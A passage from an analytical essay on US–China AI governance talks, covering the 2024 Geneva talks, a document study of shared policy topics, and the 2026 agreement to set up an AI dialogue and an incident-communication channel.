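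Siddiqui also thought the international AI safety summits had lost momentum as their hosts turned from safety to "action and impact". For the hardest questions between governments, he preferred small, recurring meetings on a narrow subject. He thought poorer countries should still have some part in AI governance. He said they needed models that resist misuse in local languages and should not bear a disproportionate share of the risks. But he saw their lack of computing infrastructure as more a development problem than a governance one.

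### The Geneva talks and the case against

The main objection to Siddiqui's approach is that two governments can publish similar documents and still have nothing useful to say to each other. The obvious evidence is the first official AI talks between the US and China, held in Geneva in May 2024 after Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to them the previous November.

According to Singer, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy specialists who wanted the United States to lift its export controls on chips. Helen Toner of Georgetown University said at the time that the real test was whether the talks would continue (*U.S. and China Seek AI Agreement*). The two governments then went more than two years without another official dialogue on AI, according to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026).

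The timing of the Geneva talks is awkward for *Promising Topics*, because Siddiqui and his colleagues were coding their documents in the same weeks and finding a fair amount of agreement in them. They had excluded subjects tied up with existing disputes, but the diplomats in Geneva did not have to. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, describes a similar pattern in other talks in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*. He writes that past efforts turned into airings of grievances or failed because of unrelated quarrels.

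Chinese experts have also proposed different lists of topics. Researchers at Tsinghua, in CSIS's translated article *中美人工智能对话可以谈些什么* ("What could a US–China AI dialogue discuss?"), saw more promise in discussing the social problems AI creates and its use against crime and terrorism than in discussing defence. But Xiao Qian, also at Tsinghua, suggested in September 2026 that the governments begin with misuse by non-state actors, which is close to Siddiqui's first recommendation.

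The document study is still useful. The Geneva talks failed over priorities, and published policies are poor evidence of those, but they are better evidence of what officials could agree to once they had decided to try. In November 2024, six months after Geneva, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons, so good relations evidently weren't necessary for a narrow agreement that both sides wanted.

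Singer argued in May 2026 that conditions had improved because China was taking extreme risks more seriously. Shanghai AI Lab had developed its own tests for them, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the lab's results resembled his company's. Singer still opposed any deal that traded chips for safety promises.

### What the governments have agreed since

That month in Beijing, Trump and Xi agreed to start a new official dialogue on AI. Officials held the first session during trade talks in the United States in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), which quotes China's commerce ministry. Xi then made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the two countries had agreed to set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, and a channel to communicate about AI incidents.

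ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' versions, which are nearly identical. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and promises another exchange "by November", while the Chinese version uses "AI Dialogue" and "in November".

An incident channel is the kind of modest, practical arrangement that Bucknall and colleagues placed under protocols, but many others had proposed similar arrangements, and there is no evidence that Siddiqui influenced the agreement. The governments also haven't settled the paper's questions about incident reporting. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the channel should carry rapid warnings of serious incidents. He expected the dialogue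 to cover human oversight and how to assess advanced models before their release. But according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), neither side had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

The published agreement also doesn't mention verification. Under it, each government can decide for itself whether something has gone wrong and whether to tell the other. The November round had not yet taken place by 17 November, and neither government appears to have announced since then that it did.
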